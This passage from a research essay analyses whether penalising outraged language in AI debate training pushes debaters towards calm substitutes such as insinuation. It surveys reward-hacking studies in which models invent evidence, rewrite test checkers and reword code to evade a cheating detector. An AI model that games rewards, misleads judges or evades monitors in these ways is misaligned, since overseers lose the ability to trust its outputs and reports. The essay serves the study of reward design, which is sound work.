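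A very high penalty also rewards saying almost nothing. Suppose a bland speech wins 45% of the time and scores 0 for outrage. Its expected reward exceeds that of argument on the merits once λ passes 3.25 and that of insinuation once λ passes 3.4, so no value of λ makes argument on the merits the best choice. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training that combines an easy reward, such as one for short answers, with a harder one for correct answers. Models can drift towards the easy reward, and lowering its weight delayed this without preventing it. The paper proposes giving credit for the easy reward only when the model also earns the hard one. In a debate, this could mean counting a low outrage score only if the debater wins. Bland speeches would then lose their advantage, but insinuation would still win more often than argument on the merits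 at nearly the same outrage score.

### The cost to sincere moral speech

A debater might also say, "It is unjust to make the poorest people carry the surgical risk for everyone else, and this scheme would do exactly that." This sentence blames the scheme and expresses some indignation, but it also gives a reason the other side can answer. Suppose a speech like this wins 64% of the time and has an outrage score of 0.40.

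Without a penalty, the honest moral argument scores higher than the argument on the merits, 0.64 against 0.58. The moral argument scores lower once the penalty weight λ passes 0.06 / 0.36, or about 0.17. At λ = 0.2 it scores 0.56, while insinuation scores 0.61. The penalty has therefore made it more rewarding to hint that the other side is hiding something than to say openly that its proposal is unjust.

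In this example, no penalty weight λ makes the honest moral argument the best choice, because using clinical language to dismiss a position as unthinkable wins more often and has a lower outrage score. Lowering λ reduces the penalty on sincere moral argument, but also on open outrage. Changing λ alone will not remove this tradeoff, but a classifier that distinguishes contempt from reasoned indignation could reduce it.

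### Does the tactic work, and does it work in calm words?

Unthinkability framing may be a poor way to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss political issues with tens of thousands of UK adults and randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise found that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over human persuaders.

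If judges respond the same way, a debater trained to win would turn to facts even without an outrage penalty. But moral reframing is a different tactic from telling someone that only a monster would consider an option. Participants in these experiments were also giving their own opinions, with no opposing debater to answer the model, whereas a debate judge has to choose between two speakers.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This suggests that a debater could also replace moral pressure with many claims, some false and others selectively emphasized, and the speech might mislead the judge while scoring close to 0 for outrage.

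To test the first premise, researchers could show judges the same debate with and without a line saying that one option shouldn't even be considered. They should include the other side's reply, because the premise is about how the tactic affects the final verdict. If the line doesn't help a debater win, debaters have no reason to reword it to avoid a penalty.

Even if the "monster" line works, its effect may come from the anger. A judge who fears looking like a monster might not care about looking unfamiliar with medical practice. The experiments on euphemism did not test this.

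The second premise, however, only requires a calm objection to do better than a reasoned one, even if it does much worse than an angry one. In the worked example, clinical unthinkability keeps two thirds of the advantage that open outrage has over argument on the merits. At λ = 0.2, it would still earn more than argument on the merits if it won just over 60% of the time, which would mean keeping less than a fifth of that advantage. Comparing angry, calm and reasoned objections to the same option, as suggested earlier, would show how much of the effect remains when the wording is calm.

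### Why the classifier misses the substitute

The third premise is almost true by definition, because an outrage classifier is supposed to give calm sentences low scores. One could object that recent language models understand implied meanings much better than older classifiers, so a designer could use one to detect the tactic itself. That may be right, but the designer would then be replacing the outrage penalty with a different one, which debaters could try to avoid in other ways.

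At λ = 0.2, clinical unthinkability gets a higher reward than argument on the merits unless its outrage score is at least 0.44. A classifier strict enough to score the ethics-board line that high would probably also penalize honest moral arguments more, since they contain more open blame.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen and calls the person who sets the target the regulator. Here, the regulator is the designer.

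**Regressional Goodhart** comes from measurement error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height and ability are related, but the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. Likewise, the speeches with the lowest outrage scores will include some that are truly calm and others whose outrage the classifier has underestimated. A better classifier would reduce this error, but no imperfect measure can eliminate it.

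**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship between a measure and what it is meant to track. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, which stops being true at some length. An outrage classifier could fail in a similar way, because people in the tweets it learned from may usually have used angry words to shame someone. After debaters are trained against the classifier, their speeches may contain far more calm shaming than those tweets did.

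**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the regulator, here the debate's designer, changes the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. Suppose the designer runs every speech through a program that replaces harsh words with mild ones. The outrage scores would fall, but the debaters might still be telling the judge not to consider the other option. In human argument, angry words and a refusal to weigh a proposal often occur together because contempt for the proposal may cause both, so removing the words does not remove the refusal.

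Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term for cases where an incentive leads an agent to change the measure through a cause the regulator had ignored. This is the closest match for the outrage penalty, because the designer wants a debater to lower its outrage score by abandoning the tactic, but the debater can lower it by changing its vocabulary.

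The cobra-breeder analogy doesn't require the debater to understand the classifier, although a capable model might learn what the classifier detects and deliberately work around it. Gao and colleagues considered the models they tested too weak to manipulate a measure actively, but they thought later systems might become able to.

These problems need different remedies. More accurate labels help with measurement error, and new labels on debate speeches help when training has made those speeches unlike the original data. If the debater has only changed its vocabulary, a more accurate measure of outrage will correctly show that the outrage is gone but still fail to detect the tactic.

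A designer could test the third premise by writing the same refusal to consider an option once in angry words and once in calm words, then comparing the scores. They should repeat the test with speeches from trained debaters, because a good result before training may not last. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a language model can express toxicity implicitly and that reward training can make this toxicity harder to detect.

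### Will training find the substitute?

In a common form of training, the debater writes several speeches, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce speeches like those with above-average rewards. If it never calls payment "remunerated procurement", it cannot learn that the phrase wins debates. It may first find good arguments about donor safety, which also have low outrage scores.

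Designers can also slow the search for substitutes with a **KL penalty**, which reduces reward as the trained model's output moves away from that of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty applies when the trained model becomes more likely to give a response that was unlikely under the starting model. This is a reasonable objection to the fourth premise, but language models are trained on a great deal of medical, legal and bureaucratic writing, so calm ways of dismissing a proposal are probably not rare.

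*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a formula for the best possible result of this kind of training:

**new probability = starting probability × exp(R/β) / Z**

R is the reward for a speech, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Speeches with higher rewards become more common, but a speech that was common at the start needs less extra reward to become dominant. A speech with a starting probability of zero can never appear.

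The table below applies this formula to the four kinds of speech from the worked example. The starting shares are invented too.

| Kind of speech | Starting share | β = 0.1, λ = 0 | β = 0.1, λ = 0.2 | β = 0.01, λ = 0 | β = 0.01, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open outrage | 10% | 25% | 6% | 99% | under 1% |
| Clinical unthinkability | 5% | 8% | 9% | 1% | 84% |
| Insinuation | 5% | 6% | 7% | under 1% | 11% |
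| Argument on the merits | 80% | 61% | 78% | under 1% | 4% |

With the stronger KL penalty (β = 0.1), the outrage penalty works roughly as the designer intended. Open outrage falls from 25% to 6%, and argument on the merits makes up most of the difference. With the weaker KL penalty (β = 0.01), the same outrage penalty replaces open outrage almost entirely with clinical unthinkability and insinuation.

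The difference comes from the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If clinical unthinkability goes from 5% to about 85% of speeches, it becomes 17 times as common, and the KL penalty on each such speech is β times the natural logarithm of 17. That is about 0.28 when β is 0.1 and 0.028 when β is 0.01. At λ = 0.2, the reward for clinical unthinkability is only 0.058 higher than the reward for argument on the merits. That gain exceeds the KL penalty when β is 0.01 but not when it is 0.1.

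This protection depends on the starting model. If half of that model's speeches already used clinical unthinkability, the debater could benefit from the tactic while barely changing. A strong KL penalty also prevents useful changes, such as learning to explain medical evidence better. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a KL penalty slows training and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that dropping it is riskier when a learned model or an AI judge provides the reward, as in most proposals for training debaters.

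A KL penalty also doesn't correct errors in the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they cautioned that this result might depend on the training settings. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly distinguish between correcting the reward signal and restricting how far a model optimises it. If the reward favours using clinical language to treat a view as unthinkable over arguing about its merits, a KL penalty can limit how much the model changes but will not reverse that preference.

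Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough, a model trained with a KL penalty can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than it was before training. This extreme case cannot arise with R = W − λc, because the reward never exceeds 1. But the classifier can still make a small error in the same direction every time, which is enough to produce the substitution in the table.

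Ackermann and colleagues propose an alternative that favours solutions whose reward changes little when the model changes slightly. They argue that models often exploit a reward through solutions that lack this stability, such as an odd format that confuses an AI judge. Their method may be less useful against substitution, since a debater can calmly dismiss an option in many ways, all with low outrage scores. They acknowledge that they have not shown whether the method prevents a model from settling on a solution when a broad range of similar solutions is also wrongly rewarded.

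The fourth premise is therefore a claim about particular training settings as well as about language models. Designers can test it by counting each kind of speech throughout training at several values of λ and β. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that strong enough KL and detector penalties reliably produced honest models on its coding tasks, which gives some reason for optimism.

### Does anything else punish the substitute?

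Debaters already get less reward when they lose, and the ethics-board line could make them lose. An opponent who notices it can ask for the boards' reasons, and the judge may think less of a debater who has none. The opponent is also being trained, so if clinical unthinkability appears in 84% of speeches, the opponent gets plenty of practice in answering it. The tactic's win rate could then fall from 66% to below the 58% for argument on the merits, and training would discourage the substitute without any change to the classifier.

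This is a strong objection to the fifth premise because it relies on the mechanism that is supposed to make debate work. The worked example leaves that mechanism out by keeping the win probabilities fixed. But the opponent can only punish the substitute if the judge accepts the reply. Openly accusing the debater of shaming the judge may also raise the opponent's own outrage score. And if a tactic persuades the judge not to consider an option, the judge may pay little attention when the opponent asks them to consider it.

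To settle this, researchers would have to keep training both debaters after the substitute appears and track how often debaters win with it. A falling win rate would show that the opponent is correcting it. If the rate stays high against a well-practiced opponent, the verdict is not punishing the substitute as the designer needs.

### Paying for only some of the work

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them are easy to measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents worried that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

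Suppose that a school can measure how well its students learn basic skills but cannot measure higher-order thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for teaching basic skills is worthwhile only if this quantity is positive:

**B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)**

B₁ is the value of slightly more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of slightly more effort on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ / C₂₂ comes from the teacher's costs and measures how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If an extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking skills, which are worth twice as much per hour, then B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the school should pay no bonus. The model assumes that teachers will do some of both without a bonus.

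Holmstrom and Milgrom reach an even stronger conclusion about home renovation. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality.

A debate's designer can measure wins and outraged words, but not whether a speech leaves the judge free to consider both options. Unlike a teacher, a debater doesn't have to divide its working hours, but giving up open outrage lowers its chance of winning, and it can recover some of that loss with tactics the designer doesn't measure.

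The economists' advice to weaken incentives is hard to follow here. A lower outrage penalty would make the "monster" line worth using again, because the debater would still get the full reward for winning. Reducing the reward for winning would weaken the incentive to use any version of the tactic, but also the incentive to find flaws in the other side's case, which is the reason for holding a debate. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that employers who cannot measure performance well can restrict what workers do. The equivalent in a debate would be rules about what a speech must include.

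Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI training. They assume, among other things, that resources are limited and that the evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, and they prove that a trained agent will then put too little effort into the aspects left out. They also observe that a new way of gaming the evaluation tends to follow each attempted fix. The proof supports the general worry about substitution but does not show that debaters will choose insinuation, or how often. In their model, the shortfall is smaller when an agent depends less on the evaluation and more on the designer's actual goals, so a debater inclined to argue fairly might change very little.

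### When a test leads to improvement

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond when they know an algorithm is evaluating them. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani et al., 2026) explains that classical models treat these responses as cosmetic, meaning that people change how they appear to the classifier but not the quality it is meant to detect. Newer models also allow for real improvement. A debater that replaces "monster" with "contraindicated" has made a cosmetic change, but replacing it with evidence about surgical risk would be a real improvement.

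Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when an evaluation can produce the kind of effort the evaluator wants. Their example is a teacher who grades students on a test and homework. Studying raises both grades, cheating raises only the test grade, and copying answers raises only the homework grade.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. Cheating and copying each raise one score faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher can then choose weights for the test and homework that make studying the student's best choice.

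If cheating and copying each contributed 5 units an hour, 24 minutes of each would match an hour of studying, leaving the student 12 minutes to improve the results further. No choice of weights would then make studying worthwhile, and neither would any more complicated grading rule that rewards better results. An evaluator cannot encourage a kind of effort if people can match its results with a smaller amount of unwanted effort.

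The same reasoning applies to debate, where the two results are the verdict and the outrage score. In the worked example, argument on the merits has one small advantage over insinuation, an outrage score of 0.04 instead of 0.05, so a large enough penalty weight λ could make it the better tactic. If insinuation also scored 0.04, it would earn more reward at every λ, because it would win more often and lose the same amount to the penalty.

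Hiding the classifier from the debater would provide little protection. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that an evaluation's decisions tend to reveal information about it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their approach to people who don't fully understand the classifier, which is closer to a debater's position at the start of training. But every reward gives the debater more information about which speeches score well, even if it never sees the classifier.

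The classroom example suggests looking for a second measure that improves with good argument but not with the substitutes for outrage. One candidate is the test for unthinkability framing, which checks whether a speech gives a reason that could be outweighed. But if a debater can pass that test by adding a trivial reason to an insinuation, the new measure will have the same weakness as the old one.

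## What happens when a kind of wording or behaviour is penalised

As of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that trains debaters under an outrage penalty and measures what replaces the outrage. Such an experiment would need two models arguing a moral question, a reward for winning, a penalty for outraged language, and a count of both the angry and calm versions of the tactic. Researchers have studied some of these parts separately. In the closest cases, a model learned to persuade a juror while losing reward for manipulative tactics, and debaters lost reward for speaking too long. Other evidence comes from people who faced bans on certain words, and from coding tasks, where researchers can check whether the unwanted behaviour has really stopped.

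### Bans on words in human speech

Members of the British House of Commons may not accuse one another of lying. If someone does, the Speaker asks them to withdraw the remark and can order them out of the chamber if they refuse. In January 2022, the Speaker ordered out Ian Blackford, who led the Scottish National Party's MPs, after he said that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had wilfully misled Parliament. The rules would have let him say "inadvertently misled", which still implies that Johnson's statement was false.

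The best-known euphemism is "terminological inexactitude". Winston Churchill used it in 1906, in a debate about Chinese labour in South Africa, and others took it up as a polite name for a lie.

In the Commons, as in AI debate, rivals argue before an audience and are penalised for one kind of accusation. Everyone present understands the polite version, so much of the accusation still gets across. But we can't tell from a few memorable phrases how many accusations the rule prevents. As an exception to the rule, MPs can make a serious charge through a formal motion. They used one in 2022 to send Johnson's statements to the Committee of Privileges, which concluded the next year that he had deliberately misled the House. An outrage penalty has no such exception, so a debater with good grounds for calling a proposal monstrous would lose as much reward as one with none.

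Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Instagram had blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and had put warnings on others. Users responded by changing the spelling of the tags, and the changes became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the groups that used the new spellings. The most committed users may have been the quickest to adopt them, so the moderation may not have caused the difference.

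Instagram was matching exact strings of letters, so users could get past it with a new spelling. Lowering an outrage score is harder, because a debater would have to change the tone of a whole speech. But the debater still has an incentive to win, just as Instagram's users still wanted to find each other's posts.

### Moral argument without a penalty

Without a reason to keep the penalised content, a model may just drop it. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* reports that a reward based only on a toxicity filter's score mostly pushes a model towards harmless text. This suggests that a model learns to disguise harmful content only if a second reward favours that content. In a debate, the judge's verdict could supply that reward whenever shaming helps a debater win.

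Rewarding moral argument may also encourage calm, categorical language even when nobody penalises outrage. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, with no reward or penalty for outrage. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of one of five ethical theories. It wrote eight answers at a time, compared them in pairs for quality of argument, and earned more reward for the ones it preferred.

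Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became more common by about one standard deviation, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. Of the style features that changed consistently, these words of obligation had the strongest link with reward. One late answer, about state execution, includes the line "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". This is a calm instruction not to weigh consequences, but it is also ordinary for a Kantian, and the prompt had asked for a Kantian argument. "May" and "might" also became more common, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe the new style as decisive rather than dogmatic.

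If calm dismissals became more common after a designer introduced an outrage penalty, the penalty might not be the only cause. Some of the increase could have come from rewarding moral argument, and only a comparison with the same training without the penalty (λ = 0) would separate the two effects.

The experiment penalised length, but the answers still grew from 780 to 1,078 words. The penalty compared each answer only with the other seven written for the same prompt, so it could not detect an increase in length that all eight shared. A designer who scored speeches for outrage only relative to one another could likewise miss a change in outrage that all the speeches shared.

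### A prosecutor that loses reward for manipulation

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that combines success at persuasion with a penalty on how the model achieves it. One model plays the prosecutor in cases that London's Old Bailey heard between 1674 and 1913. Another plays a juror and reports, after each of the prosecutor's three turns, how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence fairly easy to spot.

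The researchers first rewarded the prosecutor for the rise in the juror's probability of convicting, plus a small amount for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of two models and from 37 to 86 for the larger. The prosecutors also became less honest, inventing about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps.

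The penalised version used this reward, leaving out the formatting term:

**reward = rise in probability − 0.3 × number of listed tactics used**

Four of the eleven tactics on the list distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven are coercive and include threats and "social punishment", which sounds closest to the "monster" line. A language model read the speeches and decided which tactics each prosecutor had used.

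After 200 steps, the number of listed tactics per game had fallen by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. It fell by 72.1% and 60.5% when the prosecutors first learned from clean examples written by a stronger model. Persuasion improved less than it had without the penalty. The average rise in probability grew by 26–27% without the examples and by 31–49% with them, compared with about 76% and 132% in unpenalised training. This comparison is rough because the unpenalised prosecutors' prompt did not define the tactics.

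Coercive tactics fell more than distortive ones, but both fell, so the prosecutors did not simply swap threats for invented evidence. This is the best available evidence that a model does not always replace a forbidden tactic with another that is equally useful. It is weaker evidence about subtle substitutes, because the same model played the juror, set the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards. If a prosecutor found a kind of pressure that this model did not detect, it could sway the juror while the count still fell.

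The penalty also covered different language from an outrage penalty. Wei and colleagues give "I urge you to update your belief" as an example of coercive language, but an outrage classifier would probably ignore that sentence. Their result is therefore more encouraging for a designer who penalises the tactic itself than for one who penalises angry wording. The prosecutor also had no opponent. A defence lawyer might have exposed some of the tactics or learned to use them too.

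Just telling the prosecutors what to avoid had little lasting effect. When the prompt defined the aligned and misaligned tactics, use of the misaligned ones dropped by 6.2% and 13.8% before training, then returned during training, which rewarded only persuasion. The models' written reasoning indicated that they knew which tactics the prompt prohibited. In a separate test, extra training made the prosecutors almost perfect at recognising invented claims, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

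### Debaters with a word limit

Reward also overrode instructions in an experiment on debate itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both sides in debates about mathematics problems. A solver presents an answer, a critic responds, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. One version of the prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic still learned to nitpick, much as it did when the prompt asked for the strongest case against the solver, because it earned reward only when the solver lost.

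In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer speeches and won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer speeches. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and subtracted reward in proportion to any excess. Critics stopped winning almost every debate, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones throughout training.

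Some of the remaining language was unpleasant. Critics limited to 150 words became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic phrases, and occasionally dominated the debate. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, critics bluffed and made up quotations. In a version with a third turn, the solver answered with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

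Kenton and colleagues described these habits without counting them and did not show that the word limit caused them, so critics may not have been using emphasis in place of length to sway the judge. The extra aggression came with the loosest of the three limits. If the limit had been pushing critics towards aggression, most of it would probably have appeared at 50 words, although critics with so little space may have had no room for it.

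Of the experiments discussed here, this one is closest in format to the missing one, since it has two trained opponents and a judge. Its penalty differs from an outrage penalty because a computer can count words exactly, so a critic can't make a long critique count as a short one by wording it politely. The problems also had correct answers, and the researchers warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive language on subjective questions. They also acknowledge that the limit sometimes kept critics from explaining a subtle error properly, a drawback that designers of outrage penalties would recognise.

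### Penalties that change during training

A designer who notices a substitute can penalise it too. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this process for training with a reward model. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and gives any new reply a single score. A model trained to raise that score tends to pick up habits that earn high scores even though readers don't like them.

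Their reward at training step t is:

**r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y)**

Here x is the prompt or conversation, y is the reply, and r_RM is the reward model's score. The sum runs over all penalties active at that step. For each one, h_j is 1 if the reply shows the habit it penalises and 0 if not. The penalty weight λ was 0.5, so a reply with three penalised habits lost 1.5. This works like the outrage penalty, but uses a changing list of yes-or-no checks instead of one outrage score.

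Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and adds at most one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list. A penalty drops off the list once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient in one, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and short stories in the other. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. Each run lasted 200 steps.

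| Training | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training with the reward model alone kept raising that model's score, but the benchmark score rose and then fell. Adding evolving penalties led to a lower final reward-model score but higher final benchmark scores. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured the new method, but the advantage in counselling was similar or larger with two other graders.

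Penalising one bad habit evidently did not teach the model to avoid bad habits in general. Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". In the run with evolving penalties, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it, even though penalties on other habits were already active.

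Several of the counselling penalties also nearly repeat one another, although an earlier check was supposed to reject any new penalty that overlapped with an active one. At step 25, the system added a penalty for padding the suggestion of a simple activity with scientific explanation. It then penalised explaining the clinical reasons for an exercise (step 57), a short lecture on why a symptom matters (step 102), a long account of why a technique works (step 162), and a similar explanation placed before the suggestion (step 177). The list alone doesn't show whether the model kept lecturing in ways the existing wording missed, as a debater penalised for outrage might switch to calm condemnation, or whether the check failed and the system described one persistent habit five times.

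Retraining the reward model provides stronger evidence. The researchers paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a fresh counsellor against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Most of the habits the system now found were different from the first set.

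The change after retraining probably had something to do with the new reward model, and not just with the language model proposing different penalties each time. In another run, the counsellor held several turns of conversation with a simulated patient and the original reward model did the scoring. The system found some of the same habits as before, including stacked questions and menus of options.

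An outrage penalty might face a similar problem, with the designer correcting a known fault in the reward and training finding others. But in counselling, the old and new habits only had to please the reward model. A debater's substitute for outrage would have to keep the judge from weighing an option, which is harder. The counsellor also had no opponent, as a debater does, who could point out that it was starting every reply with "Okay".

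### Where penalties stopped cheating

Penalties have worked better in programming, where a model can cheat by passing the tests without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation on a small scale. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both the file containing its answer and the file that checks it, so it can solve the puzzle, change the puzzle, or make the checker accept any answer.

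In their main test of remedies, the researchers used a model that cheated in over 96% of cases after ordinary training. They then reduced the reward for a successful cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, while an honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The model's honest performance recovered and kept improving. The model also cheated less on ordinary programming problems outside its training. On one set of these problems, cheats fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

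Different models had learned different ways to cheat. One always rewrote the checker, while another always changed the puzzle, usually by moving the target to a number it could reach. Switching methods would not have avoided the penalty, which applied to any wrong solution that passed the check. The equivalent in debate would be a penalty whenever the judge stops considering an option for no good reason, whatever words the debater used, but a designer can't tell from a transcript when that has happened.

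*Countdown-Code* also offers evidence on whether models will learn a rare substitute during training. When the researchers trained eight models directly, only two learned to cheat. They then had models imitate about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Several previously honest models began to cheat within 100 steps of further training, though one never did. In a follow-up with smaller models, cheating started sooner when it made up more of the examples. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the result depended on how often the starting model already used each kind of speech. The results also suggest filtering the examples as another precaution. Removing the cheating ones beforehand kept cheating near zero and gave the best honest performance of any method tested, with about 78% of puzzles solved.

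A second set of coding experiments used a penalty of the same form as R = W − λc. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, gave a model a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted λ times a monitor's score, from 0 to 1, for signs of cheating. The monitor read the numbers the model computes internally while writing, not the finished code. The prompt permitted shortcuts, so cheating was common from the start. Some training problems had faulty tests that only a cheat could pass, but all the problems used to measure the results could be solved honestly.

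| Penalty weight λ | Cheating among passing solutions | Honest passes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4 |

A penalty weight (λ) of 0.5 had almost no effect, although Khalifa and colleagues had got good results from penalties of that size. A rough calculation may explain the difference. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability q, its average reward is q, while a detected cheat always passes and receives 1 − λ. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average only if λ is greater than 1 − q. If a model can solve about 78% of the puzzles, any penalty above 0.22 is enough, but if honest attempts succeed about 30% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.7. At λ = 1, just above that threshold, the model was still cheating in nearly a third of its passing solutions after 120 steps, but cheating disappeared in six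 runs that continued to between 260 and 360 steps.

The calculation leaves out the monitor's errors, and the researchers did not propose it. If it is roughly right, a penalty is least effective on a model with little chance of succeeding honestly. A debater assigned the weaker side of a question is in that position, so the penalty may have to be much larger for it than for its opponent before arguing fairly becomes the better choice.

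A weight of 10 worked here because the monitor was very accurate. Given a cheating and an honest solution to the same problem, it scored the cheating one higher about 98% of the time. An ordinary outrage classifier makes far too many errors for a weight that large.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler detector based on how often each word appeared in the code, with more weight given to unusual words. At first it told cheating from honest solutions very well, with an AUC of .96. During training against this detector, again with λ = 10, the model gradually changed the wording of its code but kept the shortcuts. By step 240, the AUC had dropped to .14, so the detector usually rated cheating solutions as more honest than the honest ones. It missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and 46% of the passing solutions in training were cheats.

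This is the clearest case of substitution among the experiments on models described here, because the new wording served exactly the same purpose as the old. An outrage classifier is more sophisticated than a word count, but it also responds to wording.

Another text-based detector, which combined features of the code's structure with signs of copied answers, still worked after 240 steps, and only 1.2% of passing solutions were cheats. The experiment therefore doesn't imply that every text-based detector will fail. When the researchers kept only the seven features for detecting copied answers, cheating rose to 10.5% by step 120. In the run where the word-based detector failed, the monitor of internal activity, which had played no part in the reward, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

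## How far wording sways judges and how far the opponent corrects it

A debater that replaces outrage with calm condemnation benefits only if the calmer wording still sways the judge after the opponent replies. Researchers do not appear to have tested this with unthinkability framing, but they have measured how far other kinds of rhetoric sway judges in AI debates and how often a debate leads judges to correct a mistake.

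### Rhetoric in detective debates

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of rhetoric, using four short detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal, and could use only facts from the story.

The researchers produced four plain debates, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in each of four manipulative styles. They did this for both sides and made two versions each time, which gave 64 manipulated debates. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

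| Style | What the debater did | Shift towards the manipulated side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Used information from early in the debate to frame later points | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
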